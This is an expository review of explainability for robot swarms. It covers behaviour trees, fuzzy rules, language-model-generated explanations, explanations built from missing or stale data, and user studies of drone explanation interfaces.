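If a simulator leaves out a cause, more runs will not reveal it and can make a wrong explanation look more precise. Suppose rain on the antennas broke the relay's link, but the simulator does not model rain. If the engineer sets the link to fail, repeated runs may still show that the failure mattered, though not what caused it. If the engineer never considers the link, the simulated drones will communicate perfectly, and the engineer may wrongly blame the search pattern.

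One safeguard is to repeat the mission first with nothing changed, since a simulator that almost never reproduces the failure is probably missing something. Starting the repeats shortly before the failure also gives errors less time to build up. But these repeats can't test earlier causes, such as a poor choice of search area at launch, because they start after that choice was made.

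## Readable robot rules and reports written by language models

Engineers cannot read a neural network's rules, so they have to experiment on it. They can avoid part of that work by giving the robots a controller that people can read, such as a behaviour tree or a set of fuzzy rules. They can also use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to turn the swarm's logs or sensor data into sentences for the operator. Readable rules show what one robot will do in a given situation, but not what the group will do. A language model can describe the whole group clearly, but the description may be false.

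### How a behaviour tree works

A behaviour tree arranges a robot's checks and actions in branches. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick passes down from the root, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or, for an unfinished action, running. The main nodes that organise the branches are sequences and selectors. Both try their branches in order, but a sequence stops if one fails, while a selector stops as soon as one succeeds.

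Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, used these trees to control kilobots, small cheap robots that move by vibrating. The robots had to carry imaginary food to a circular nest in the middle of an arena. A robot picked up an item by entering the surrounding food region and delivered it by returning to the nest. In simplified form, the best tree was a selector with three branches:

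1. If not in the food region, move forward.
2. Turn left and, if the food is no closer than before, move forward.
3. Turn left.

The tree ticks twice a second. While the robot is in the nest, the check in the first branch succeeds and the robot moves forward. Once it enters the food region, that check fails, so the selector tries the second branch, and the robot turns and advances until it leaves the region. The first branch then takes over again and probably carries the robot back to the nest. To find out why the robot turned left, an engineer needs only the tree and one sensor reading, which shows that the robot was in the food region, where the first branch fails.

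### Evolving trees that people can read

A program evolved the kilobots' tree over 200 generations, starting from random trees. In each generation, it simulated a swarm of 25 robots running each tree, kept the trees whose swarms collected the most food, and recombined and altered them. Simulated robots running the best tree collected 7.5 per cent of a theoretical maximum, and real kilobots collected 5.8 per cent. Low percentages are expected because the maximum assumes that every robot travels back and forth by the shortest path without interruption.

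Reading the full tree also revealed a useless part. One check in the third branch succeeds only if the robot gets 59 millimetres closer to the nest in half a second, but a kilobot covers about 4 millimetres in that time. Finding a similar flaw in a neural network's weights would be much harder. The tree was short partly because the program penalised trees too large for a kilobot's small memory. Jones and colleagues concede that larger trees might collect more food but would be harder to analyse.

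In a later study, *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019) had nine robots evolve trees on their own computers while pushing a frisbee towards one wall of an arena. One successful tree had 134 nodes, and nine were left after another program removed the parts that could never affect the robot's behaviour. The researchers compared logs of simulated runs and confirmed that the two versions behaved identically.

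The short tree has two main rules, besides a standard one for avoiding collisions. If the frisbee is not straight ahead, the robot drives in an anticlockwise circle and steers towards the frisbee when it comes into view. If the frisbee is straight ahead, the robot drives forward only when it is roughly facing the target wall. Otherwise, it turns to face the opposite wall and stops. This explains why the robots tend to push the frisbee towards the target wall, even though no rule sets that wall as a destination.

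Understanding the rules helped the researchers improve them. By adjusting four numbers, they roughly tripled a single robot's score in simulation, from 0.039 to 0.12, and raised the swarm's score from 0.27 to 0.30. The score is the frisbee's average speed towards the wall as a share of a robot's top speed. But these researchers were the tree's designers, and neither study tested whether an operator could understand a tree, let alone during a mission.

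### Why one robot's rules are not enough

Before the adjustments, a robot alone could not push the frisbee reliably and sometimes pushed it in circles. Two robots running the same tree could push it steadily. When the frisbee veered to one side, one robot spent more time on its circling rule, which brought the frisbee back, while collision avoidance kept the two robots apart. The tree contains no rule for cooperation, and the researchers worked out how the pair cooperated by watching simulations.

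They also simulated swarms of up to 16 robots. The score rose faster than the number of robots until there were seven, then levelled off. Reading the tree could not have revealed this threshold, because it depends on how robots crowd around a single frisbee.

A tree specifies what a robot does for each set of inputs, but in a swarm of 100 robots those inputs depend on what the other 99 have just done. Even the kilobots' second branch depends on other robots, because each robot estimates its distance from the food using messages relayed by its neighbours. Predicting what the swarm will do from the tree therefore usually requires a simulation. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a tree does not make the swarm's behaviour predictable, though they hope this understanding will help researchers find ways to predict it.

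Readable rules still help explain the group's behavior when combined with a record of the mission. If each robot logs which branch it is running, an engineer can see that 40 of 100 robots have been turning left for a minute and look up the check that keeps failing. With a neural network, the engineer could learn from the log only that the robots were turning.

In *Evolving Behaviour Trees for Supervisory Control of Robot Swarms*, Hogg, Harvey and colleagues apply the same method to the supervisor, producing trees that represent strategies for guiding the swarm rather than rules for a single robot. Such a tree could explain why a supervisor redirected the group, but not why the robots responded as they did.

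### Fuzzy rules for assigning drones

Fuzzy logic lets a program use words such as "high" and "low" without a sharp cut-off. A battery at 70 per cent charge might count as "sufficient" to degree 0.6 and "limited" to degree 0.4. *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes using fuzzy rules to plan missions for drone swarms. One of its example rules postpones a task when its priority is low and the risk is high.

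Suppose the risk is high to degree 0.7 and the priority is low to degree 0.4. Under a common convention, "and" takes the smaller number, so the rule for postponing the task applies to degree 0.4. Another rule might favour continuing the task to degree 0.6. The program combines the two results into a single recommendation, here probably to continue. A complete explanation would mention both rules, because both contributed to the result.

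The planner can also learn from simulations or real missions. Learning can change a rule's weight or the point at which a risk counts as high, but not the rule's wording or structure. The rules stay readable, but their words may no longer carry their ordinary meaning. After training, the planner might treat a light breeze as a high risk. An operator who read "postponed because the risk is high" would then think the weather was worse than it was, even though the explanation described the rule accurately. Özcan and colleagues recognise that tuning could make the system less intuitive and plan to monitor the quality of its explanations.

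Their paper describes a design and reports no experiment, so they have yet to test their expectation that operators will understand the planner's decisions better than those of ordinary learned planners. The rules belong to a planning program that allocates tasks, so they explain a multi-robot team's assignments rather than emergent behaviour.

### What language models have done for swarms so far

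*SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025), *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) and *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) use language models to translate commands for groups of robots. UAV-SwarmAgent also reports what the drones found, but none of the three systems explains the group's behaviour.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | What the researchers measured |
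|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmChat | Keywords such as "move" and "patrol" | Four suggested commands, one of which the user sends to a robot | Scores for each part of the program and a "satisfaction" level |
| CommandSwarm | A spoken or typed command | A behaviour tree for simulated robots | Similarity to a reference tree, and whether the tree was valid |
| UAV-SwarmAgent | One sentence and an aerial map | Routes for up to five drones, then camera frames and locations of suspected incidents | Incidents found, false alarms and flight time |

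SwarmChat confirms that it has sent a command and that a robot has received it, but does not explain why the robots do anything. Its "satisfaction" level comes from a formula that converts a count from zero to three into a level from "Low" to "Very High", not from a survey of users. For the command "run right", the published results list the user's intent as "Patrol mode activated", so even a short status message may need checking.

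CommandSwarm's language model has to build its tree from a fixed list of permitted checks and actions, and a separate program rejects any tree that breaks the rules. Majeed and Majid trained the model on 2,063 artificial examples and tested it on 50 new commands. When the prompt contained no sample trees, the share of valid trees rose from zero before training to 72 per cent afterwards. With two samples in the prompt, it rose from 94 to 98 per cent. But a valid tree may still make the swarm do the wrong thing. The checking program also rejects any output that includes explanatory text, which is sensible when robots must execute the output, but shows that writing these trees is a very different task from explaining them.

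*MinionsLLM* (Garcia Rincon and Ferrante, 2025) likewise uses language models to write behaviour trees, and it also tested how well simulated robots performed with the trees. The better training method produced valid trees 92.6 per cent of the time and improved task performance by 33 per cent on average. An operator could read a tree from either system, but it would show only the rules for an individual robot.

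UAV-SwarmAgent comes closest to answering the questions people ask about a search. An operator might type that one of the houses could be on fire. A language model then picks places on the map to inspect, and an ordinary program divides them among the drones. On each drone, a smaller model checks camera frames for signs of the incident. In 255 simulated missions, run without human operators, the drones found the incident 244 times but also raised many false alarms. A typical mission returned 37 frames, and in a typical wildfire mission only 57 per cent of the frames showed the fire.

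Sautenkov and colleagues also worked out why the other 11 missions failed. In five, the model had placed no inspection point near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In six, a drone flew over the incident but the camera model did not report it. An operator would want this kind of explanation after a missed casualty, but the researchers produced it, not the system. They also knew where each incident was because they had put it there, whereas an operator would not know.

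Other recent work is also mainly about control. In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), for instance, language models wrote the code for personal gesture interfaces, which people used to steer 50 simulated robots.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that observes what an agent senses and does, then builds a simple model that imitates its behaviour in similar situations. A language model uses this simple model to write an explanation. Participants who received these explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately. The tests included a rescue task with several agents, but the method explains what an individual agent does, not a pattern across the group. The simple model may also imitate the agent well while relying on different information. The explanation would then help people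 predict the agent's actions but give the wrong cause for them.

### Telling a traced account from a fluent one

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives an example of an explanation that someone can check. A rover travelling from waypoint A to waypoint B senses an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the program can use its record of events to answer that a sensor reading suggested an obstacle, that the rover must not hit obstacles, and that the program therefore changed the plan. It can also show the operator an image of the obstacle.

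The same kind of checking is possible in a swarm, although the evidence is spread over many robots. A reasonable test for a written explanation is whether a reader can trace each causal claim to a log entry, a rule in the controller or a counterfactual run. Suppose a language model writes about the missed casualty in the earlier example: "The swarm missed the casualty because rain cut the relay's radio link in minute 12 and the drones beyond it turned back."

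| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The relay's link failed in minute 12. | An entry in the relay's log |
| The drones turned back because they had lost contact. | The rule for lost contact, and logs showing that these drones ran it |
| The failed link made the miss more likely. | Simulated repeats with the link working and with it broken |
| Rain cut the link. | A test of the radio in rain, or a simulator that models rain accurately |

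A weather report would show that it was raining, but not that the rain cut the link. If the engineer has evidence for only the first three claims, the explanation should leave the rain out or present it as a guess. A better version would be: "The relay's link failed in minute 12, and the drones beyond it turned back. In simulated repeats, a failed link made it much more likely that the swarm would miss the casualty. The cause of the link failure is unknown."

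This version is longer and less satisfying than the original. A language model can easily write either one, and an operator cannot tell from the wording which is better supported. The risk is greatest when the logs contain an obvious possible cause. If a drone lands with its battery at 30 per cent, a language model may write that it landed because the battery was low, when it landed because a crewed aircraft was approaching. The operator might then recall the other drones unnecessarily to recharge them.

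Fixed templates avoid much of this risk for questions that designers can anticipate. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) includes a drone's explanation that it handed over supplies "instead of going towards the depot" because it had reached the first responder and had not yet delivered the supplies. A program can fill in a sentence like this directly from the conditions behind the drone's choice.

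Language models are more useful when operators phrase questions in unexpected ways or ask follow-up questions. An operator who has heard about the failed link may ask why no other drone took over as relay, and then whether the same thing could happen in the next search area. Few designers would write templates for every such exchange. A language model can also ask which alternative the operator has in mind, leave out irrelevant details, and put engineering terms into plain words.

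Designers could keep these advantages while limiting what the language model is allowed to claim. In an early version of UAV-SwarmAgent, one model changed the scale of the map coordinates without notice, which shifted every route, so Sautenkov and colleagues gave the route calculations to a fixed program. An explanation system could similarly use log queries and simulations to find causes, and use the language model only to put the results into words. Another program could reject any causal claim that did not cite one of those results, much as CommandSwarm rejects trees with unapproved actions.

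Such a check would catch a citation to a nonexistent log entry, but would be less likely to catch a citation to a real entry that does not support the claim, such as one showing only that the rain started shortly before the link failed.

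## Explanations built from missing or outdated data

An explanation can cite a real log entry for every claim and still be wrong because an entry that would have changed the answer never arrived. Each robot in a swarm records only what happens near it, links fail, and reports reach the operator late. These problems can reduce an explanation's soundness, or how accurately it describes the system. The experts surveyed for *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* named soundness as one of three main difficulties in explaining swarms. One expert said that limited bandwidth, the number of robots and environmental conditions together make perfect communication unlikely.

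### What each robot knows

In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) propose a process for showing that a swarm is safe and apply it to robots that store and fetch jackets in a public cloakroom. They suggest that each robot should hold at most 2 GB of data and exchange data with other robots, or with the operator's terminal, only within 5 metres. A robot farther than that from the terminal can then report to the operator only by driving closer or by having other robots relay its message.

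The storage limit affects images much more than text. A robot that logs one kilobyte a second would take 23 days to fill 2 GB, but one that saves a megabyte of images a second would fill it in about 33 minutes and then have to overwrite data. The images may be the best evidence of why a robot acted.

*Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms* (Jones and Hauert, 2024) describes robots that build a shared frame of reference by observing one another and exchanging messages, without a central map. A robot can then report where something happened relative to the rest of the swarm. But each robot keeps only a limited set of observations, so the observations used for an old report may no longer exist.

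Researchers often leave out communication limits. *MoRoCo* (2025), a paper on robot fleets with several operators, notes that existing ways of supervising a fleet typically rely on a consistent link to it. *Connectivity-Aware Graph Extension for Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration* (2026) finds that most papers on multi-robot exploration assume ideal communication.

A swarm may also work well over links that are too poor to support explanations of its behaviour. *EgoSwarm* (2026) reports that dropping 30 per cent of the messages between robots and delaying the rest by an extra 100 milliseconds reduced average success on three tasks only from 72.2 to 66.7 per cent. A robot that misses one message can often act on the next, but an explanation may depend on the message that was lost.

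### From a robot's log to the operator's screen

Suppose half of a 50-drone swarm lands, as in a case one drone pilot imagined, and the operator asks why only those drones landed. The reason is that drone 17 detected a crewed aircraft at 14:02:10 and warned the drones around it, which landed within 15 seconds. The explanation can go wrong at every step between the drones and the operator's screen.

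| Step | What happens | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Drone 17 misjudges the aircraft's position by 300 metres. | It places the aircraft over the wrong drones. |
| Time-stamping | Drone 17's clock is 20 seconds fast. | The warning seems to come after the landings, so it can't have caused them. |
| Relaying | The record of the warning is lost, but several low-battery reports get through. | It blames the batteries. |
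| Merging | The ground station fills in the last known positions of eight silent drones. | It counts drones that have landed as still flying. |
| Wording | A program turns the merged data into one sentence. | It leaves out how many drones reported. |
| Display | The sentence appears at 14:05, after the aircraft has left. | The operator keeps the other drones away from airspace that is now clear. |

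The operator sees only the final sentence, which looks the same whether or not any of this has happened. Longo suggests that designers ask whether the interface marks values the system inferred to fill gaps, whether the operator can tell a measured casualty location from a predicted one, and whether the interface shows conflicts between sensors or merges them. These questions would expose part of the problem. For the eight silent drones, a label such as "last known position, 14:01" would be enough, as long as every later program keeps it.

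Lost reports distort explanations more than they distort counts and averages. Losing a few battery readings shifts the average slightly, but losing the only record of the aircraft that caused the swarm's behavior gives the operator the wrong cause.

### Thirty reports from fifty robots

When an explanation relies on a count, the interface can at least calculate how much the missing reports could change it. For example, a swarm of 50 robots might be choosing between two sites. Thirty have reported, and 24 of those favour site A. The screen displays "80 per cent agreement", which is correct for the 30 robots but may be far from correct for the whole swarm.

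If N is the number of robots, r the number that have reported and a the number of those that agree, the true share lies between two limits:

lowest share = a / N

highest share = (a + N − r) / N

The share of the swarm that favours A is between 48 per cent (24/50), if none of the 20 silent robots agrees, and 88 per cent (44/50), if all of them do. A majority is 26 robots, so A has one only if at least two of the silent robots also favour it.

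If the silent robots were a random selection, the 30 reports would still be good evidence. The true share would probably be between about 70 and 88 per cent, and a majority would be almost certain. But robots often fall silent together, as when 20 drones fly behind the same ridge. Those drones may also have lost contact with the other 30, and since a swarm reaches consensus through local exchanges, they may have settled on site B.

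Old reports widen the range. Suppose six of the 24 reports favouring A are several minutes old, and those robots may have switched to B since then. Only 18 robots are then known to favour A, and the true share could be anywhere from 36 to 88 per cent.

An interface could state this briefly: "Of the 30 drones that have reported, 24 favour site A. Another 20 have not reported, so A may not have a majority." If the operator asks why the swarm is heading for A, the answer should cover only the drones that have reported: "The drones that favour A are heading there because their scouts rated it higher. The station has no data on where the other 20 are going." An operator in a hurry may prefer a single percentage, but "24 of 30, 20 silent" is almost as short and requires no assumption about the silent drones.

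An interface can put limits on a figure such as "80 per cent", but no similar formula exists for a cause such as "the batteries were low". For a cause, the interface could list the missing records that might change the answer, such as the logs of the drones nearest to where the landings began.

### Measuring soundness and withholding explanations

One surveyed expert wanted the programs that explain swarms to measure the soundness of each explanation before showing it to the operator. Neither this expert nor Naiseh and colleagues proposed a specific measure. It is not obvious what one would look like, because soundness compares an explanation with the true state of the swarm, and the ground station lacks that information.

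In simulation, engineers know the true state. They could simulate many missions, delete 40 per cent of the reports from each, and check how often the explanation from the remaining reports matches the one from the full record. Suppose the two match in 90 per cent of missions when drones stop reporting at random, but in only 60 per cent when a whole cluster stops. The interface could then warn the operator whenever a cluster stops reporting. During a real mission, it could also check the share of robots that have reported, the age of the oldest report behind the explanation, and whether new reports fit the explanation.

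Another expert suggested that it might be better not to show an explanation that doesn't match the swarm's current state. Naiseh and colleagues support this concern with earlier findings that errors accumulate when operators act on outdated information. For example, an operator might read that drones are bunching because two search areas overlap, and move the areas apart. If the next explanation still describes the swarm as it was before the change, the operator may move the areas apart again and leave a gap in the search.

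However, withholding the explanation probably leaves the operator without one at the worst moment. Links are likely to fail in storms, behind buildings or under jamming, when the swarm is also more likely to behave strangely. Without an explanation, the operator will probably guess, perhaps from even older information. The operator could also take a blank space to mean that nothing needs explaining. Longo cites research on the psychological effects of increasingly autonomous weapons, according to which jammed sensors and missing information can leave operators feeling powerless when they most need to act.

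Much of this conflict disappears if the interface separates past events from the present. "The drones landed at 14:02 because an aircraft was approaching" remains true after the aircraft has gone, but any suggestion that the aircraft is still there becomes false. A dated explanation, with a note that the station has received nothing from that area since 14:03, is therefore safer than an undated one or none. If the missing reports could change the stated cause, the interface should withhold the cause but still show the dated facts and list the reports that have yet to arrive.

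Rules agreed before the mission can fill some of the remaining gap in the data. In the hurricane case, the interface can report that the silent drones should be patrolling their areas, as long as it marks this as an expectation, since a silent drone may have crashed.

### Who puts the explanation together

A ground station can collect records from all the robots and assemble the explanation, or the robots can do part of this work and send only the result. The choice affects how much data the swarm must transmit and which evidence is kept.

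Suppose each of 50 drones sends one kilobyte of log data a second, and a report needs four transmissions on average to reach the station. The swarm then transmits 200 kilobytes a second, or 360 megabytes in half an hour, and the drones nearest the station carry most of it. A larger swarm sends more reports and, if it covers more ground, has to relay each one further. However, the station can then compare events that happen far apart, and its copy of a drone's log survives if the drone crashes.

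The robots could send much less data to answer a simple question, such as how many drones favour site A. Each drone could add its own answer to the totals it receives from drones further out, then pass a single 20-byte message towards the station. The whole swarm would transmit about one kilobyte per answer. But a total does not show which drones agreed or when, and if a message travels by two routes, the swarm may count some drones twice.

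Questions about causes need more detail, but seldom all the data. The drones could keep their own logs until the operator asks why 25 of them landed, then send only the ten seconds before each landing. At the same rates, this takes about one megabyte, including relays. This is probably the best compromise for most questions, but it fails if the link is down when the operator asks or if the drone with the needed record has been destroyed.

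Nazzari and colleagues now connect the operator to the robots through a base station computer. They hope to run their gesture system on the robots themselves, so that an operator could use any robot within sight and hearing. An explanation system could also run on the robots, so it would not depend on a single station. But each robot could base its explanations only on the data it had received, so two robots might give two operators different accounts of the same event.

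More communication would make either arrangement easier. In *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, Hauert (2026) argues that swarms should exchange information globally or almost globally and share situational awareness. Robots that all receive the same information would be easier to explain, but they would not be a swarm in the strict sense.

### Reconstructing the mission afterwards

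After a mission, engineers can collect the drones and download logs that never reached the station. The explanation can then be more complete, but it also has to help people share responsibility for what the swarm did. For this, Longo calls for both traceability and explainability. Traceability requires records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and explainability requires brief reasons during the mission and more detailed ones afterwards. Longo distinguishes both from transparency, which is a working understanding of how the data sources, algorithms and decision rules fit together.

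Hepworth and colleagues treat explainability as part of transparency, whereas Longo separates them. Longo's separation is more useful after an accident, because a system can keep a perfect log without recording any reasons, or give a convincing reason that no log supports. Longo also warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which a dashboard displays reasons and confidence scores but nobody has the power to check or correct the decision.

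Suppose the operator in the two-site example approved a move to A, and the downloaded logs show that all 20 silent drones had settled on B. A record that contains only the approval makes the operator look careless. Longo therefore asks that logs include the decision, what the operator could see, and the reasons available at the time. In this case, the log would show that the screen displayed "80 per cent agreement" and nothing about the silent drones.

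Longo gives an example that divides responsibility among four roles. Interface engineers are responsible for communicating uncertainty faithfully, and operators for interpreting what they see and deciding when to intervene. Mission commanders are responsible for objectives and acceptable risk, and the organisation for training and procedures. Under this scheme, the engineers bear much of the responsibility for the misleading percentage. More of it would fall to the operator if training had covered silent drones and the screen had shown the number of reports.

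In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) propose that swarms record each robot's battery status, sensor inputs, motor outputs and behaviour, the swarm's overall arrangement, and every intervention by the operating team. Independent investigators would combine these records with witness testimony to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. A governance board with the power to change how the swarm operates would appoint the investigators and have direct access to the data.

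This list of records should probably also include what was on the operator's screen and the messages between robots, since a false warning can spread through a swarm by message while every robot's sensors and motors work normally. Winfield and colleagues knew of no research on investigating swarm accidents, so nobody has yet tested whether such records would be enough. They suggest starting from recent work on accidents with social robots.

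Assurance also requires that an investigator be able to establish facts about the whole group. In the cloakroom example, Abeywickrama and colleagues require that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots outside the delivery site stand still at any time, and that the number standing still rises by less than 10 per cent when a tenth of the swarm loses all communication. If 30 of 50 robots report and two of those 30 are stationary, the true share could be from 4 to 44 per cent, so the operator cannot tell whether the swarm is meeting the 10 per cent limit. An investigator can find out later only if the robots that lost contact kept their own logs with accurate times.

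Even complete logs may not provide a simple explanation. Abeywickrama and colleagues draw a straight chain from one robot's fault, through its neighbours, to a hazard for the whole swarm, but acknowledge that the real sequence can be hard to separate into distinct events and causes. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), which builds on their process, criticises earlier mathematical models of swarms for not using data from simulations. Using such data would make it easier to trace results from one model to another.

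Privacy rules may remove some of the evidence. For a swarm of firefighting drones, Winfield and colleagues recommend recording data for investigations, but also deleting images that are irrelevant to firefighting as soon as a drone has processed them. If a drone fails to recognise a fire in an image, it will class the image as irrelevant and delete it. The investigator will then know that the drone flew over the fire, but not whether smoke, a dirty lens or the recognition program caused the failure. Keeping encrypted images for a few days, and opening them only after an accident, would preserve this evidence but reduce privacy somewhat and require more storage.

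## What happened when operators were given explanations

Experiments with simulated drones suggest that explanations help people follow a mission, at least until several explanations arrive at once. People also tend to accept wrong explanations. Both findings come from small groups, and most participants watched recordings and could not control the drones.

### Four different benefits

An explanation could improve an operator's understanding, trust or speed, or lead to more correct interventions. Suppose a drone reports that it is following a person because its camera has detected one. An operator who can say what the drone is doing and why has understood the report. An operator who relies on the report without checking it trusts it, and may also act faster. But to intervene correctly, the operator must let the drone continue if it is following a person and call it back if it is following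 a ball.

One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. Suppose the drones send 100 reports, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. An operator who accepts 72 of the true reports and rejects 10 of the false ones makes 82 correct decisions. If persuasive explanations then lead the operator to accept all 80 true reports but reject only two false ones, the operator still makes 82 correct decisions. The operator now trusts the drones more and probably works faster, but accepts 18 false reports instead of 10.

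Experimenters therefore have to count both kinds of decision. Mercado and colleagues did this in the study described earlier and found that people became better at both using and rejecting a software agent's advice. Researchers who work with groups of drones have mostly measured understanding and trust.

### Two explanations at once

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested a screen that showed four drones on a map, with each drone's status and camera feed at the side. Each drone switched by itself between states such as searching and tracking. When a drone changed its behaviour, for example by flying lower and slower because it had detected mist, an explanation appeared automatically.

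In the first version, a box described the drone's action, the reason for it, and the changes to its speed and altitude. Twenty-six students reviewed recordings of this version, and 83 per cent could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. The researchers then placed a short message beside each drone on the map, pairing the event with the drone's response. A larger box, showing the camera images used for the decision, appeared only when the drone's confidence was below a set level. If a drone needed manual control, an icon of a handheld controller blinked.

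They tested the new version on 78 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of these crowd workers watched one of five recorded missions, each about 90 seconds long. Seven people with drone experience, including pilots and developers, watched all five. The recording froze after an explanation appeared, and participants described what they thought was happening. The crowd workers also answered multiple-choice questions about the mission and rated their workload.

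| Mission | What the drones reported | Aware of all the drones' actions | Mission status perceived correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False person | A person, in fact an object on the ground | 87.5% | 23% | 66 |
| Mist | Mist, correctly | 100% | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Two events, brief explanations | A real person, and mist that was not there | 64% | 39.5% | 86 |
| Two events, detailed explanations | A real person, and mist that was not there | 48% | 32% | 84.5 |
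| Failure and new route | A mechanical failure and a changed route, both correctly | 70% | 49% | 74 |

When one drone reported a person and another reported mist, 64 per cent of the crowd workers understood both drones' actions with brief explanations, compared with 48 per cent with detailed ones. The most common complaint across the five missions was that things happened too fast. One expert had time to read the details for only one drone. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that an interface should leave out operational details, such as changes in speed, when several events happen at once.

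The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers do not give the number of viewers for each mission, but 78 people across five missions is about 16 each, so 64 and 48 per cent are roughly ten people and eight. With groups that small, the margin of error on the 16-point difference is about 34 points either way. An experiment would need about 150 people per mission to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of 16 points.

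Other results complicate the case for brevity. The mission with the mechanical failure used detailed explanations, yet 70 per cent of viewers understood both drones' actions. Viewers of the brief and detailed explanations reported about the same workload. The amount of detail may instead have changed what people noticed. With brief explanations, 88 per cent fully understood that a drone had detected a person. With detailed ones, 87 per cent noticed the report of mist, but only a quarter recognised that the other drone had switched from searching to tracking. That quarter is hard to reconcile with the 48 per cent who supposedly understood both actions. The extra text may have drawn attention to the mist report, which was false and less important than the switch to tracking.

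From the 109 people who passed a screening test, the researchers also discarded 31 sets of answers as vague or irrelevant and three more for other reasons. This would leave 75 participants rather than the 78 they report. More importantly, an overwhelmed viewer may well write a vague answer, so these exclusions could have made the explanations look clearer than they were.

### Believing a false report

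Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it. When a drone mistook an object for a person, the crowd workers perceived only 23 per cent of the mission's status correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent when a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts also believed a person was there. Yet 87.5 per cent of the crowd workers who watched the false detection knew what the drone was doing, so they had understood the explanation without realising it was false.

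Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment cannot show this, because every mission included explanations. To test it, researchers would have to show the same false detection to three groups: one with no message, one with a bare notice that the drone was tracking a person, and one with reasons and camera images. If all three groups accepted the false detection equally often, the explanation would not be the cause. Explanations might even reduce such mistakes, since the images give the operator something to check.

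The false person may also have been harder to judge than the mist. Ten of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the video came from the mission with the false person. About 81 per cent of that mission's viewers had looked at the video or said they wanted to, so some may have misread the evidence rather than ignored it. The expert result is also uncertain. With only seven people, the true share of such experts who would accept the false detection could be anywhere from 29 to 96 per cent.

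In at least one other task, explanations kept people from trusting an AI system blindly and improved their decisions. Abioye and colleagues cite an online experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues in which participants used the system to tell safe mushrooms from poisonous ones. The difference from the drone task may be how much time people have to check. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20 per cent of the crowd workers said they had looked at both video streams.

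The redesigned screen also gives the least help with confident mistakes, because it shows the camera images only when a drone is unsure. In the mission with two events and brief explanations, the drone that wrongly reported mist was highly confident, so viewers saw only the short message. Two of the seven experts noticed the error. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also suggest prioritising explanations of actions that could jeopardise the mission, which would reduce this problem. For example, a drone that leaves the search to follow something it has mistaken for a person does more harm to the mission than one that loses some time by slowing down for imaginary mist.

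### Filtering explanations before the operator sees them

A program can also stand between the robots and the operator and decide what to display. Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, designed such a program for drones that deliver packages. They wanted each explanation to be as simple as possible while still including everything the operator needs. The process has five steps:

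1. Each drone compares its current beliefs and intentions with its previous ones. If enough of them have appeared or disappeared, it produces an explanation.
2. In a normal situation, the explanation gives the drone's next action and sometimes the reason. If the drone has had to abandon its plan, the explanation also mentions the action it did not take. For example, the drone is flying to package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone has already delivered package 1.
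3. An assistant program collects the explanations from all the drones. It looks for contradictions, removes unnecessary information, and adds facts that a single drone could not have known.
4. If there are still too many explanations, the assistant filters them.
5. The operator sees what is left.

The filter can be fixed or adaptive. With a fixed filter, each drone gives its explanation a priority, and the assistant discards everything below a threshold. With an adaptive filter, the assistant's response depends on how many explanations are waiting. Suppose the filter has three thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 (invented numbers, since designers have to find suitable values by experiment). With seven explanations waiting, the assistant shortens the contrastive ones by removing the rejected alternative. With 12, it reduces the number of explanations instead. With 20, it does both.

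As the screen fills up, the phrase "instead of package 1" disappears first, though it may be what the operator wants to know about. The reason can remain, and an operator who remembers the drone's earlier plan can work out what was dropped, but someone watching ten drones may not remember it.

### Whether filtering helps

In *Human-agent Explainability*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues had already tested a fixed filter on 27 students. They randomly assigned 11 to receive no explanations, eight detailed ones and eight filtered ones. All watched the same simulated deliveries, ending with a busy sequence of ten drones, and then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

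Students who received either kind of explanation rated their own understanding at a median of 4, compared with 3 for those who received none. The filter also made the explanations seem less excessive. When asked whether the final sequence had too many details, students with detailed explanations gave a median rating of 3.5, and those with filtered ones gave 2.5.

This does not show that filtering improved understanding, although the researchers consider that hypothesis proven. When asked whether one viewing had been enough to understand the simulation, students with detailed explanations gave a median of 4 and those with filtered explanations gave 3. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058), but it was in the opposite direction to the one the hypothesis predicted. The students seem to have found the full explanations excessive but still felt that they understood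 more with them.

The later study compared different ways of filtering explanations. It had 90 participants in three groups of 30, all of whom received explanations. The final sequence had ten drones, 27 packages and nine unexpected situations in just over a minute and a half.

| Average answer | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter with contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation helped me understand (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
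| The final sequence had enough detail (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.57 |
| Ten drones were not overwhelming (1 to 5) | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 |
| Packages delivered (true number 30) | 15.0 | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| Unexpected events (true number 12) | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

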